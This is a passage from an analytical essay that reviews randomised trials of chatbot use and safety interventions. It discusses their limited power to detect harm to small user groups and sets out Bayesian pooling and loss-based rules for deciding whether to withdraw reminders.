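*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a 28-day trial in which 981 people were asked to use ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day. The nine conditions combined three types of conversation (personal, non-personal or open-ended) with three modes (text, neutral voice or expressive voice). The conditions had no significant effects on outcomes such as loneliness.

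Everyone in the trial used the chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened to them without it. It also had only about 109 people per condition, so if one in ten was isolated, each condition had about 11 isolated people. Comparing light and heavy users wouldn't reliably show the chatbot's effect either, because participants chose how long to talk beyond the minimum, and loneliness may have led some to talk more.

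In *AI emotional support is better only when chosen*, Shi, Fang and colleagues (2026) used the same trial to study whom people want to talk to about personal matters. The share who would choose AI rose from 25.4% to 31.9% over the 28 days. It rose by 11.6 percentage points among people assigned personal conversations and 9.5 points among those assigned open-ended ones, but fell by 1.2 points among those assigned non-personal ones. The trial assigned conversation types at random, so these differences don't measure which kinds of user change their minds most.

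The three groups also differed in their preference for AI before the trial. In the personal group, 31.6% would have chosen AI, compared with 20.2% in the non-personal group. With about 327 people in each group, chance would produce differences this large in well under 1% of trials. Shi and colleagues adjusted for the starting preference, but an imbalance this unusual is a reason for some caution about the exact size of the shift.

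Their two shorter experiments are a better model for studying different users. Participants recalled an emotional experience, said whether they would rather discuss it with a human or an AI, and were then randomly assigned to one or the other. Among the 944 people analyzed, AI support did better than human support only for those who had preferred AI, a difference that the average across all participants would have hidden.

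Shi and colleagues recorded the preference before assigning partners, as a subgroup analysis requires, and registered their hypotheses before the second experiment. They used GPT-4o in the first experiment and Claude Opus 4.6 in the second. Their combined analysis used only a random intercept for each experiment, so it assumes that getting an AI partner had the same effect with both models.

### Tests of safety interventions

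*People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial that tested both AI use and a safety intervention. In the trial, 2,302 people in the UK talked to GPT-4o for 20 minutes. A control group discussed hobbies. The other eight groups discussed health, careers or relationships, and differed in whether the chatbot had a safety-oriented prompt, was prompted to give specific advice, and had the user's personal information.

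About 76% of people in the advice groups later said they had followed the advice, compared with 60% in the hobby group. Right after the conversation, well-being was 0.09 lower in the advice groups than in the hobby group (95% interval 0.03 to 0.15). Two to three weeks later the difference was 0.02, and the interval included zero.

The safety prompt made the chatbot offer fewer suggestions. It had no detectable effect on well-being or on how often the chatbot produced harmful advice. But in every group, a filter also caught potentially harmful replies and had the chatbot write new ones. Without the filter, 22 of the 2,302 participants would have seen at least one such reply. The trial therefore tested the safety prompt on people whom the filter already protected, which left little harm for the prompt to prevent.

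Because an average can hide harm, Luettgau and colleagues also counted people whose depression or anxiety scores worsened by a clinically meaningful amount. About 6–8% of people in every group did, with no clear difference between groups. With around 970 people per version of the prompt at follow-up, the margin of error for the difference between two versions is about 2.3 percentage points, rising to about 7 points for a subgroup containing one in ten participants. If the safety prompt had doubled the rate in that subgroup from 7% to 14%, the trial would have had a 36% chance of detecting the increase.

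The trial found that religious people, younger people and experienced chatbot users were more likely to follow the advice. Luettgau and colleagues point out that these groups could be at greater risk if the advice were bad, but following advice does not in itself show harm. People who followed the advice also improved more than those who didn't. This comparison is even weaker evidence, because people decided whether to follow the advice after the conversation, and the same pattern appeared in the hobby group.

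For one of their models, Luettgau and colleagues argue that a single Bayesian analysis needs no correction for multiple comparisons. Gelman and colleagues made a similar argument for multilevel models, but theirs depends on shrinkage, which pulls the estimated effects toward one another. A Bayesian model that gives each effect its own wide prior doesn't do this, and its 95% intervals exclude zero by chance about as often as ordinary confidence intervals do.

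#### A tutor that withholds answers

Bastani and colleagues tested a guardrail in Turkish high schools. According to *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), 839 students practised maths with ordinary GPT-4, with a version whose guardrail withheld direct answers, or without AI, and then took an exam without help. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* (2026) reports that students who had used ordinary GPT-4 did worse on later unassisted work, and that the guardrail largely removed this harm.

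A trial of reminders needs this kind of comparison, which includes the AI system with the guardrail, the system without it, and no AI. A trial that compared only the guarded tutor with no AI could have shown that the tutor did little harm, but not that the guardrail was the reason.

The guardrail could still harm a group of students without the average showing it. A hint may be enough for a student who nearly understands a problem, while a student who is lost may need to see the solution. *Examining Variation in How Guided AI Tutors Resolve Student Impasses* reviewed earlier work and found no study of whether a guarded tutor changes its help when a student stays stuck. A trial could test for such harm by measuring maths ability beforehand and comparing the guardrail's effect on weaker and stronger students.

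#### Telling people that they are talking to an AI

Among these trials, *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (Rauchfleisch and Jungherr, 2026) comes closest to testing reminders. In it, 1,500 UK adults talked to a chatbot that argued for one of 60 policies. A control group saw no label. A second group saw a card before the conversation and a banner throughout it, both saying that the chatbot was an AI. A third group was also told that the chatbot had instructions to change their minds, and saw those instructions.

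The chatbot moved opinions by 12.6 points on a 100-point scale in the control group and 13.1 points in the group with the AI label. The fuller disclosure cut the shift to 6.3 points. The AI label also had little effect on how warmly people felt toward the chatbot. It probably gave them no new information, since 98–99% of people in every group knew they had talked to an AI.

That fits Campos-Castillo's point that users already know a chatbot isn't human, but it doesn't settle the argument about reminders. The participants had a short conversation about politics with a chatbot they had never used, so they had no bond with it that a reminder could disturb. The main outcome was also persuasion, not loneliness.

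Rauchfleisch and Jungherr set a limit of 3.7 points in advance and showed that the label's average effect on persuasion was smaller than that in either direction. This is stronger evidence of a small effect than a non-significant result, but it applies only to the average. An estimate for a group of one person in ten would have a margin of error of about 7.6 points, twice the limit.

They did test one trait in advance, how much participants supported the policy at the start. Those who opposed the policy were angrier and silently argued back more, but the fuller disclosure did not significantly change this pattern.

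#### Talking to hostile users

In *Taming toxic talk*, Foote, Kumar and colleagues (2026) used chatbots as the intervention. They invited Reddit users to talk to a chatbot about their behaviour online after moderators in seven large communities had removed their comments. Of the 893 who agreed, some went to a control group with no conversation, and the others got one of five versions of the chatbot, which took approaches such as telling stories or appealing to community norms.

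In the second of two waves, 34% of conversations included some self-reflection and 11% included some hostility. None of the versions significantly changed how toxic people's comments were over the following month.

In a follow-up analysis, Foote and colleagues found that people with a more hostile history were less likely to have a good conversation. They suggest that the chatbot may have worked best on people who were unlikely to be toxic anyway. Conversation quality can't show whether the chatbot's effect differed between users, because the control group had no conversations. A direct test would compare later behaviour with and without the chatbot, separately for people with more and less hostile histories.

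Only about 12% of those invited agreed to take part, so the results may not apply to everyone else. But Foote and colleagues did not pay participants, which makes them more like the people a real programme would reach.

### How large a harm these trials could detect

The next table shows the smallest effect that five of the trials could each detect with 80% power, among all participants and among a subgroup containing a tenth of them. To put the trials on the same scale, the calculations assume outcomes with a standard deviation of 1. They also assume no dropouts, and equal groups where the exact sizes are unknown.

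| Trial | Comparison | People compared | Detectable average effect | Detectable effect in one user in ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Luettgau and colleagues | Safety prompt or minimal prompt | About 2,050 | 0.12 | 0.39 |
| Rauchfleisch and Jungherr | AI label or no label | 1,003 | 0.18 | 0.56 |
| Fang and colleagues | Personal or non-personal topics | About 650 | 0.22 | 0.69 |
| Zhao and colleagues | Two weeks or one day without AI | 625 | 0.22 | 0.71 |
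| Guingrich and Graziano | Replika or word games | 183 | 0.41 | 1.31 |

Adjusting for people's starting scores makes the estimates more precise. If those scores explain 45% of the variation, as Rauchfleisch and Jungherr assumed when planning their trial, the smallest detectable effect shrinks by about a quarter. Repeated surveys also help, and the p-value that Zhao and colleagues report implies a standard error slightly more than half the size the simple formula gives.

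Even so, none of these trials could reliably detect a loss of 0.15 in a group that makes up a tenth of participants, which is the harm to isolated users in the first invented example. The trial by Luettgau and colleagues, the largest of the five, would detect it about 19% of the time. Finding no significant difference between user groups in trials of this size is therefore weak evidence that the groups respond alike.

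### Patients, physicians and schools

Clustering makes some of these comparisons even less precise. In *Directional AI Advice*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2026) report a trial at a Chinese hospital whose data can support both a precise comparison and a much noisier one. They first randomised 179 physicians. The patients of 62 physicians never got a chatbot. Half the patients of the other 117, chosen at random, got access to a medical chatbot before their appointments.

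Access to the chatbot reduced the share of visits that ended in a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%, and raised the share that included diagnostic tests by 2.7 points, from 23%. Only 17% of those offered the chatbot used it, so the effect on actual users was much larger.

These estimates compare patients who saw the same physician, which removes the effect of differences in physicians' habits. With about 5,800 visits in each group, the standard error for prescriptions would be about 0.6 percentage points if the chatbot's effect didn't vary between physicians.

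Chen and colleagues also tested whether physicians who saw patients with access to the chatbot began to treat their other patients differently, and found no such spillover. This test compared patients without access across the two groups of physicians, so differences between physicians no longer cancel out. The table shows how the standard error depends on ρ, the similarity of visits to the same physician, for invented values of ρ.

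| ρ for prescriptions | Standard error of the spillover | 95% margin of error |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.6 points | 1.2 points |
| 0.05 | 1.3 points | 2.6 points |
| 0.20 | 2.4 points | 4.8 points |

If ρ were 0.20, the margin of error for the spillover would be larger than the chatbot's direct effect. Chen and colleagues randomised physicians within specialties, which should reduce this noise, but the finding of no spillover is probably still less certain than one would expect from the number of visits.

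In the trial, the chatbot's effects were also larger among physicians who said they were open to patients' input, and among those who had prescribed the most before the trial. Each physician is in effect a site, and the comparison includes only 117 of them. If the true effect on prescriptions varied between physicians with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points, the standard error for the difference in effect between two halves of the physicians would be about 1.6 points. An analysis that ignored this variation would give 1.2.

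The chatbot added a caution in 88% of its mentions of antibiotics, but recommended diagnostic tests without any caution in 94.5% of mentions. Chen and colleagues plausibly attribute this difference to developers' fear of liability. The trial had no second chatbot without guardrails, so it can't show how much of the change in treatment the guardrails caused.

The tutoring experiment by Bastani and colleagues randomised clusters of students, not individuals. If the clusters were classes of 20 and the intracluster correlation ρ were 0.15, for example, the design effect would be 3.85, and the 839 students would provide about as much information as 218 independent students.

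Other education trials include several sites, but often too few to show how much an effect varies between them. *AI tutoring can safely and effectively support students* (2025) reports an exploratory trial of a supervised AI tutor in five UK secondary schools. For five sites, the earlier calculation for developers gives a 95% interval for the underlying standard deviation of 0.6 to 2.9 times the observed one. For the 19 sites in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (2026), the interval would be 0.76 to 1.5 times. A trial of a safety intervention that large could begin to measure how much its effect varies between sites.

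### Pooling across issues, tasks and test questions

Rauchfleisch and Jungherr used partial pooling to estimate the effect of the fuller disclosure on each of 60 policy issues, not on different groups of users. Each issue had about 25 participants, or eight per experimental group, so a separate estimate for one issue would have a standard error of about 9.5 points. On average, the disclosure reduced persuasion by only 6.8 points. If it had reduced persuasion by exactly that much on every issue, about 14 of the 60 separate estimates would still have shown an increase.

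After pooling, all 60 estimates showed a reduction, the smallest being 2.0 points, but they don't establish that the disclosure worked on every issue. A rough calculation from the smallest estimate suggests that τ was about 4.7 points and that each issue's own data had a weight of about 0.2. (This assumes issues of equal size, a normal distribution, and a smallest estimate about as extreme as expected among 60.) With those values, the disclosure would have made the chatbot more persuasive on four or five of the 60 issues. For the issue with the smallest estimated reduction, the probability of an increase would be about one in three.

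Pooling across issues is also easier to justify than pooling across users. Sixty issues give a fairly good estimate of τ, but a company may have only four user groups. Issues were also randomly assigned, so the people who discussed one issue were similar to those who discussed another, whereas isolated users differ from other users in many ways besides isolation.

A 2026 trial of AI assistance for novices in laboratory tasks also pooled its results across tasks, not user groups. That can show whether AI helps on a typical task, but not whether some people benefit more than others, because the model could fit equally well if every novice gained a little or a few gained a lot.

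Researchers also use hierarchical models for AI benchmarks, where the groups are test questions or types of question. The mathematics is similar, but the problem is easier because a developer can run an AI system on the same question with and without a guardrail, as many times as it likes, while a person can go through a trial only once and in one condition. Benchmark users also usually want an accurate overall score, so it matters little if shrinkage makes the estimate for one unusual question less accurate. Such an error matters more when the groups are people, because the unusual group may be the one that the intervention harms.

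None of the results in this section comes from a model that pools a safety intervention's effects across both user groups and deployment sites. The Reddit experiment's design was suitable because it randomised individuals within seven communities. But Foote and colleagues used only a random intercept for each community, so their model assumes that each chatbot has the same effect in all seven. Letting the effects vary would have been more realistic, though there was too little data to learn much about any one community. If the 893 people were spread evenly, each of the seven arms across the two waves would have about 18 people per community. With τ at 0.08 standard deviations, a community's own result for one chatbot would get a weight of only about 5%.

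## Deciding whether a group is harmed

In the four-group trial, data from isolated users alone give a 93% probability that reminders harm them, while the pooled analysis with τ at 0.08 gives 62%. Whether the company should keep showing them reminders also depends on how bad it would be to keep a harmful reminder or withdraw a helpful one. A 62% chance of harm is plenty of reason to withdraw a reminder that might prompt thoughts of suicide, but it may not be enough if the worst likely effect is annoyance.

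The law can also limit the choice. New York requires reminders for every user, so a company there could change the wording for isolated users but could not drop the reminders.

### Tests, probabilities and losses

The most familiar rule is a test with a fixed Type I error rate. The isolated users' estimate is not significantly below zero, so under this rule they keep getting reminders. A second rule withdraws the reminders when the posterior probability of harm exceeds a threshold. With a 90% threshold, the isolated users would lose the reminders if their data were analyzed alone, but keep them under the pooled analysis. A third rule assigns a loss to each mistake and picks the action with the lower expected loss.

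The FDA describes the same three approaches in its 2026 draft on Bayesian drug trials. It writes the criterion for success as

Pr(d > a) > c,

where d is the treatment effect, a is the smallest effect that counts as a benefit and c is the required probability. To look for harm, a company would use Pr(d < 0) > c instead. The approaches differ in how the company chooses a and c:

- To calibrate to the Type I error rate, it sets a to zero (or to a margin) and finds the c that keeps false positives at 2.5%, by algebra or simulation.
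- To read the posterior directly, it decides how large a chance of being wrong it can accept. A 98% probability of benefit leaves a 2% chance of no benefit. This works only if the prior accurately reflects what people knew beforehand.
- To weigh benefits and risks, it raises a until the benefit outweighs the known risks, or chooses a and c to minimise expected loss.

The FDA considers calibration suitable for complex adaptive designs and for priors that carry no outside information. It says the usual 2.5% limit on false positives may not be appropriate when the analysis borrows information. Borrowing assumes that the other data are relevant, and those data usually show an effect, so judging the analysis by what happens when there is no effect contradicts that assumption. If the FDA agrees to drop the limit, a company can instead calculate how often a positive conclusion would be correct under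 several assumptions about the true effects, including pessimistic ones.

Ji (2026), in *Regulatory Expectations for Bayesian Methods in Drug and Biologic Clinical Trials*, reports a stronger objection from the statistician Frank Harrell. He argues that decision-makers need the probability that a treatment works given the data, and that tying this probability to long-run error rates causes confusion.

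For isolated users, though, the relevance of the other groups' data is in dispute. A company that drops the limit on Type I errors because it trusts those data should still check how its rule performs when the data are misleading.

### Putting a cost on each mistake

Let p be the probability that reminders harm a group. Withdrawing a helpful reminder costs 1, and leaving a harmful one in place costs L. The expected cost is pL if the company keeps the reminder and 1 − p if it withdraws it. Withdrawal is therefore better when pL > 1 − p, which is the same as

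p > 1/(1 + L).

If L is 4, the threshold is 20%. Both the pooled 62% and the separate 93% exceed it, so the company should withdraw the reminders. If L is 0.5, the threshold is 67%, and only the separate analysis supports withdrawal. The same is true for any L between about 0.07 and 0.6. If the company considers missed harm at least as bad as a lost benefit, both analyses support withdrawal.

The value of τ may still need to be justified. With the tightest prior tried earlier, a half-normal with a scale of 0.05, the probability of harm was 18%, just below the threshold even when L is 4.

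Manski (2026), in *Systemic Methodological Dysfunction in Statistical Research for Clinical Decisions*, derives the same kind of threshold for a doctor who must choose between monitoring a patient and treating aggressively. When treatment changes how severe an illness is but not who gets it, the doctor should treat if the probability of illness exceeds

(cost of treating a healthy patient) / (cost of treating a healthy patient + cost of not treating an ill one).

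Dividing the numerator and denominator by the first cost gives 1/(1 + L). Manski objects that hypothesis tests ignore these costs and that nothing in testing theory justifies the conventional error rates.

*Statistical inference for statistical decisions* (2019) gives an example in which a new treatment might lengthen life by four years on average or shorten it by eight months. A conventional test has a 20% chance of rejecting the treatment if it is better and a 5% chance of adopting it if it is worse. If the treatment is better, the test's expected loss is 0.2 × 4 = 0.8 years. Swapping the two error rates cuts the worst-case expected loss to 0.2 years.

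Tests for harm have the same problem. Requiring a 97.5% probability of harm is right only if L is 1/39, meaning that withdrawing a helpful reminder is 39 times as bad as leaving a harmful one in place. Opocher (2026), in *Producing Policy Recommendations*, reviews a calculation by Tetenov that needs no prior because it compares the worst expected loss from each kind of mistake. By this calculation, a one-sided 5% test is best if losses from wrongly adopting a policy count about 102 times as much as losses from wrongly rejecting one. For a 1% test the figure is about 970, and the same formula gives about 280 for a 2.5% test. In a test for harm, the new policy is withdrawal, so the heavier weight falls on wrongly withdrawing the reminder.

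The threshold also affects how well pooling works. The next table shows how often each rule would withdraw reminders from isolated users if, as before, μ is 0.061 and τ is 0.08.

| Rule | Analysis | Withdrawn if the true effect is −0.15 | Withdrawn if the true effect is +0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of harm above 97.5% | Separate | 32% | 0.2% |
| Probability of harm above 97.5% | Pooled | 0.5% | below 0.001% |
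| L = 0.5 (above 67%) | Separate | 86% | 8% |
| L = 0.5 (above 67%) | Pooled | 44% | 0.4% |
| L = 4 (above 20%) | Separate | 99% | 44% |
| L = 4 (above 20%) | Pooled | 97% | 27% |

When L is 4, pooling loses little power. It misses the harm in 3% of trials instead of 1%, and it makes far fewer mistaken withdrawals. The severe loss of power described earlier came from combining pooling with a cutoff that hardly ever allows withdrawal. But with a low threshold, even the pooled rule would take a useful reminder away from isolated users in about a quarter of trials.

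### When larger harms cost more

A fixed L treats a tiny harm and a severe one as equally bad. It is usually more sensible to let the cost grow with the size of the effect. If θ is the true effect, leaving a harmful reminder in place costs L × |θ| and withdrawing a helpful one costs θ. The company should then withdraw the reminder if

L × E[max(−θ, 0)] > E[max(θ, 0)],

where E is the average over the posterior. The left side is the expected harm, weighted by L, and the right side is the expected benefit.

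If L is 1, the rule is to withdraw the intervention whenever its posterior mean effect is below zero, whatever the probability of harm. Suppose a reminder has a 70% chance of raising a group's wellbeing by 0.05 and a 30% chance of lowering it by 0.50. The expected effect is 0.035 − 0.15 = −0.115, so the company should withdraw the reminder even though it will probably help.

In the pooled analysis of isolated users, the expected harm is 0.039 and the expected benefit is 0.018, so withdrawal is better whenever L exceeds 0.46. At L = 0.5, the pooled analysis now narrowly favors withdrawal, as the separate analysis does.

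Opocher also reviews work on whether pooling leads to better decisions in the worst case. If effects can differ between groups without limit, the rule with the smallest worst-case loss never pools. If the differences are bounded but not negligible, shrinkage can do better than both separate estimates and complete pooling. The company has to choose the bound, which takes much the same judgement as choosing a prior for τ.

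### Collecting more data first

A company can also postpone the decision and run another study. *When is the statistical evidence strong enough?* (Epanomeritakis and Viviano, 2026) treats this as a third option and calculates an "A-value", the highest cost at which another study is still worth running. The calculation needs only an estimate and its standard error. If two studies have the same p-value, the less precise one has the higher A-value, because a decision based on it could be a larger mistake.

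They applied it to 42 evaluations of cash-transfer programmes, assuming a $10 million rollout. The median A-value was about $3,500 and the mean was $310,000, so a few programmes accounted for most of the value of further research. If a follow-up study cost $500,000, only three programmes would justify one. A method that shrank the estimates toward a common prior gave different priorities. It relied so heavily on the prior for programmes with imprecise estimates that new data seemed unlikely to change its recommendation.

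Pooling has the opposite effect for isolated users, because it moves their estimated effect close to the point where the decision flips. If gains and losses count equally, a second trial with another 400 isolated users would be worth about 0.007 standard deviations of wellbeing per affected user under the pooled analysis. Under the separate analysis it would be worth only 0.0004, because withdrawing the intervention already looks right and the new data would rarely change that.

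Epanomeritakis and Viviano leave out the benefits people lose while they wait, which is reasonable if the delay is short. A company that keeps reminders on during a long follow-up should also count the harm the reminders may do.

### No evidence of harm, or evidence of no harm

If the 95% interval for the effect on isolated users runs from −0.35 to +0.05, it includes both zero and a loss more than twice as large as the one in the first invented trial. A company might still report that it found "no evidence of harm" to these users because the interval includes zero.

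To show that reminders do no important harm to isolated users, the company needs a non-inferiority margin, the largest loss it is willing to overlook. It might choose 0.05, half the benefit that general adults get. The whole 95% interval would then have to lie above −0.05, which requires a 97.5% probability that the effect is above −0.05 (in the FDA's notation, a is −0.05 and c is 97.5%). The isolated users' own data give a probability of 16%, and the pooled analysis gives 66%, both well below 97.5%.

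Meeting this standard requires many more users. If reminders have no effect on isolated users, the trial would need about 12,600 of them for an 80% chance of meeting it. If reminders help them by 0.10, about 1,400 would be enough.

Pooling makes the standard easier to meet because results from other groups pull the group's estimate up. Suppose the true effect on isolated users is exactly −0.05. An analysis of their data alone would wrongly clear the reminder in 2.5% of trials. With μ at 0.061 and τ at 0.08, the pooled analysis would wrongly clear it in 8% of trials, and raising μ to 0.20 would increase that to 78%. If someone expected reminders to harm a group, a claim that they are safe for that group should therefore rest on the group's own data.

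The margin can also be too wide. If the company allowed a loss of 0.30, an interval from −0.16 to −0.04 would pass even though it shows clear harm. *Risk-aware product decisions in A/B tests with multiple metrics* (2024) recommends a second test for guardrail metrics, the measures that a product change must not make worse. Under this rule, the company ships a change only if it passes the non-inferiority test and shows no significant deterioration.

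### Admitting groups to a policy

A company could also start with no reminders and give them only to groups that seem likely to benefit. Acharya and Yener (2026), in *From Unsupervised Subgroups to Hypothetical State-Intervention Policies*, tested such a rule on health data. They sorted people into three to six groups by traits such as age and family history, then estimated how much each group would gain from a change such as lower blood glucose. A policy could cover up to 70% of those eligible. In one version, a group qualified only if a partial pooling model gave at least a 90% probability of benefit. A stricter version required the lower confidence bound on the benefit, adjusted for the number of groups, to be above zero.

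For glucose and obesity, the pooled rule selected the same people as using no rule. In the glucose analysis, the stricter rule admitted no group, and the estimated share of people without diabetes was 64.7%, compared with 73.0% to 73.5% under the pooled rule or no rule. Differences between the methods of forming groups were not statistically significant.

The results provide little evidence about whether the pooled rule would keep out a group that a policy harms, because the rule changed nothing in those two analyses. The data were also observational (nobody assigned people to lower glucose), so the estimates depend on how well the model adjusted for other differences between people.

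In the four-group trial, a 90% requirement, which corresponds to an L of 9, would make the decision for older adults depend on pooling. Their probability of benefit is 88% from their own data and 91% after pooling, so they would get reminders only if the company pools. General adults and students would qualify easily, and isolated users would not qualify.

Acharya and Yener ranked groups by average benefit multiplied by group size. In their analysis of smoking and sleep, they therefore passed over small groups with high rates of epilepsy, even though the estimated effects for those groups were positive. A clinic with a limited budget may have to rank groups this way. A company doesn't have this reason to put small groups last, because software can show or hide a reminder for any number of users.

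### A reporting plan

Before seeing any results, the company should write down its groups, its measure of isolation, whether isolated users are in the pool, its prior for τ, its value of L and its margin. The FDA likewise expects drug companies to specify and justify the prior and the success criterion in advance.

Before the trial, the company should simulate the whole procedure, including the final decision. The simulations should cover reminders that do nothing, reminders that help everyone, and reminders that help most users but harm one small group, which is the case where pooling does worst. If users come from schools or clinics, the simulated users should too. The FDA asks for the simulation code and a comparison with simpler designs, which here would mean a separate estimate for each group.

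Afterwards, the company should publish each group's raw and pooled estimates side by side, under several values of τ. For isolated users, the results would look like this:

| Analysis | Estimate | 95% interval | Probability of harm | Withdraw if L is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Own data only | −0.15 | −0.35 to +0.05 | 93% | 0.07 |
| Pooled, τ = 0.20 | −0.11 | −0.29 to +0.07 | 89% | 0.13 |
| Pooled, τ = 0.08 | −0.02 | −0.16 to +0.11 | 62% | 0.6 |
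| Pooled, τ = 0.05 | +0.03 | −0.07 to +0.13 | 29% | 2.4 |
| Complete pooling, τ = 0 | +0.09 | +0.06 to +0.12 | below 0.001% | over 100,000 |

The last column uses the fixed-cost rule and lets readers apply their own value of L. A reader who sets L at 4 would withdraw the reminders in every row except the last, which assumes that isolation makes no difference. If L is 1, the decision depends on whether τ is nearer 0.05 or 0.08, and four groups are too few to tell.

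### Knowing who is isolated

A company has to know which users are isolated before it can withdraw reminders from them. It could ask users about their friendships or infer isolation from their conversations, and many would object to either. The information could leak, or the company could use it to sell them things. The company would also misclassify some users.

A trial needs this information only from people who agree to take part. Acharya and Yener point to work by Athey and Wager in which analysts use sensitive traits to adjust for differences between people while developing a policy but leave those traits out of the policy itself. A company could likewise measure isolation in a trial and base the final rule on something less private, such as session length.

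A substitute like this has to be fairly accurate. Suppose one user in ten is isolated, and 60% of isolated users and 10% of everyone else have long sessions. Only 40% of users with long sessions are then isolated. With the effects from the first invented trial, reminders change the wellbeing of users with long sessions by 0.4 × (−0.15) + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0 on average. If harm and benefit count equally, withdrawing reminders from these users has no net benefit. A more accurate substitute would work better but would also reveal more about who is isolated, which brings back the privacy problem.

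The company could instead treat everyone the same. In that trial, the majority's total gain is six times the isolated users' total loss, so the company would keep reminders for everyone unless it counted harm more than six times as heavily as benefit. Uniform treatment protects users' privacy, but keeping the reminders harms isolated users. The company therefore has a reason to measure isolation in a trial with consent, even if it never plans to sort its users. If it finds harm, it can look for wording that is safe for isolated users and use it for everyone.
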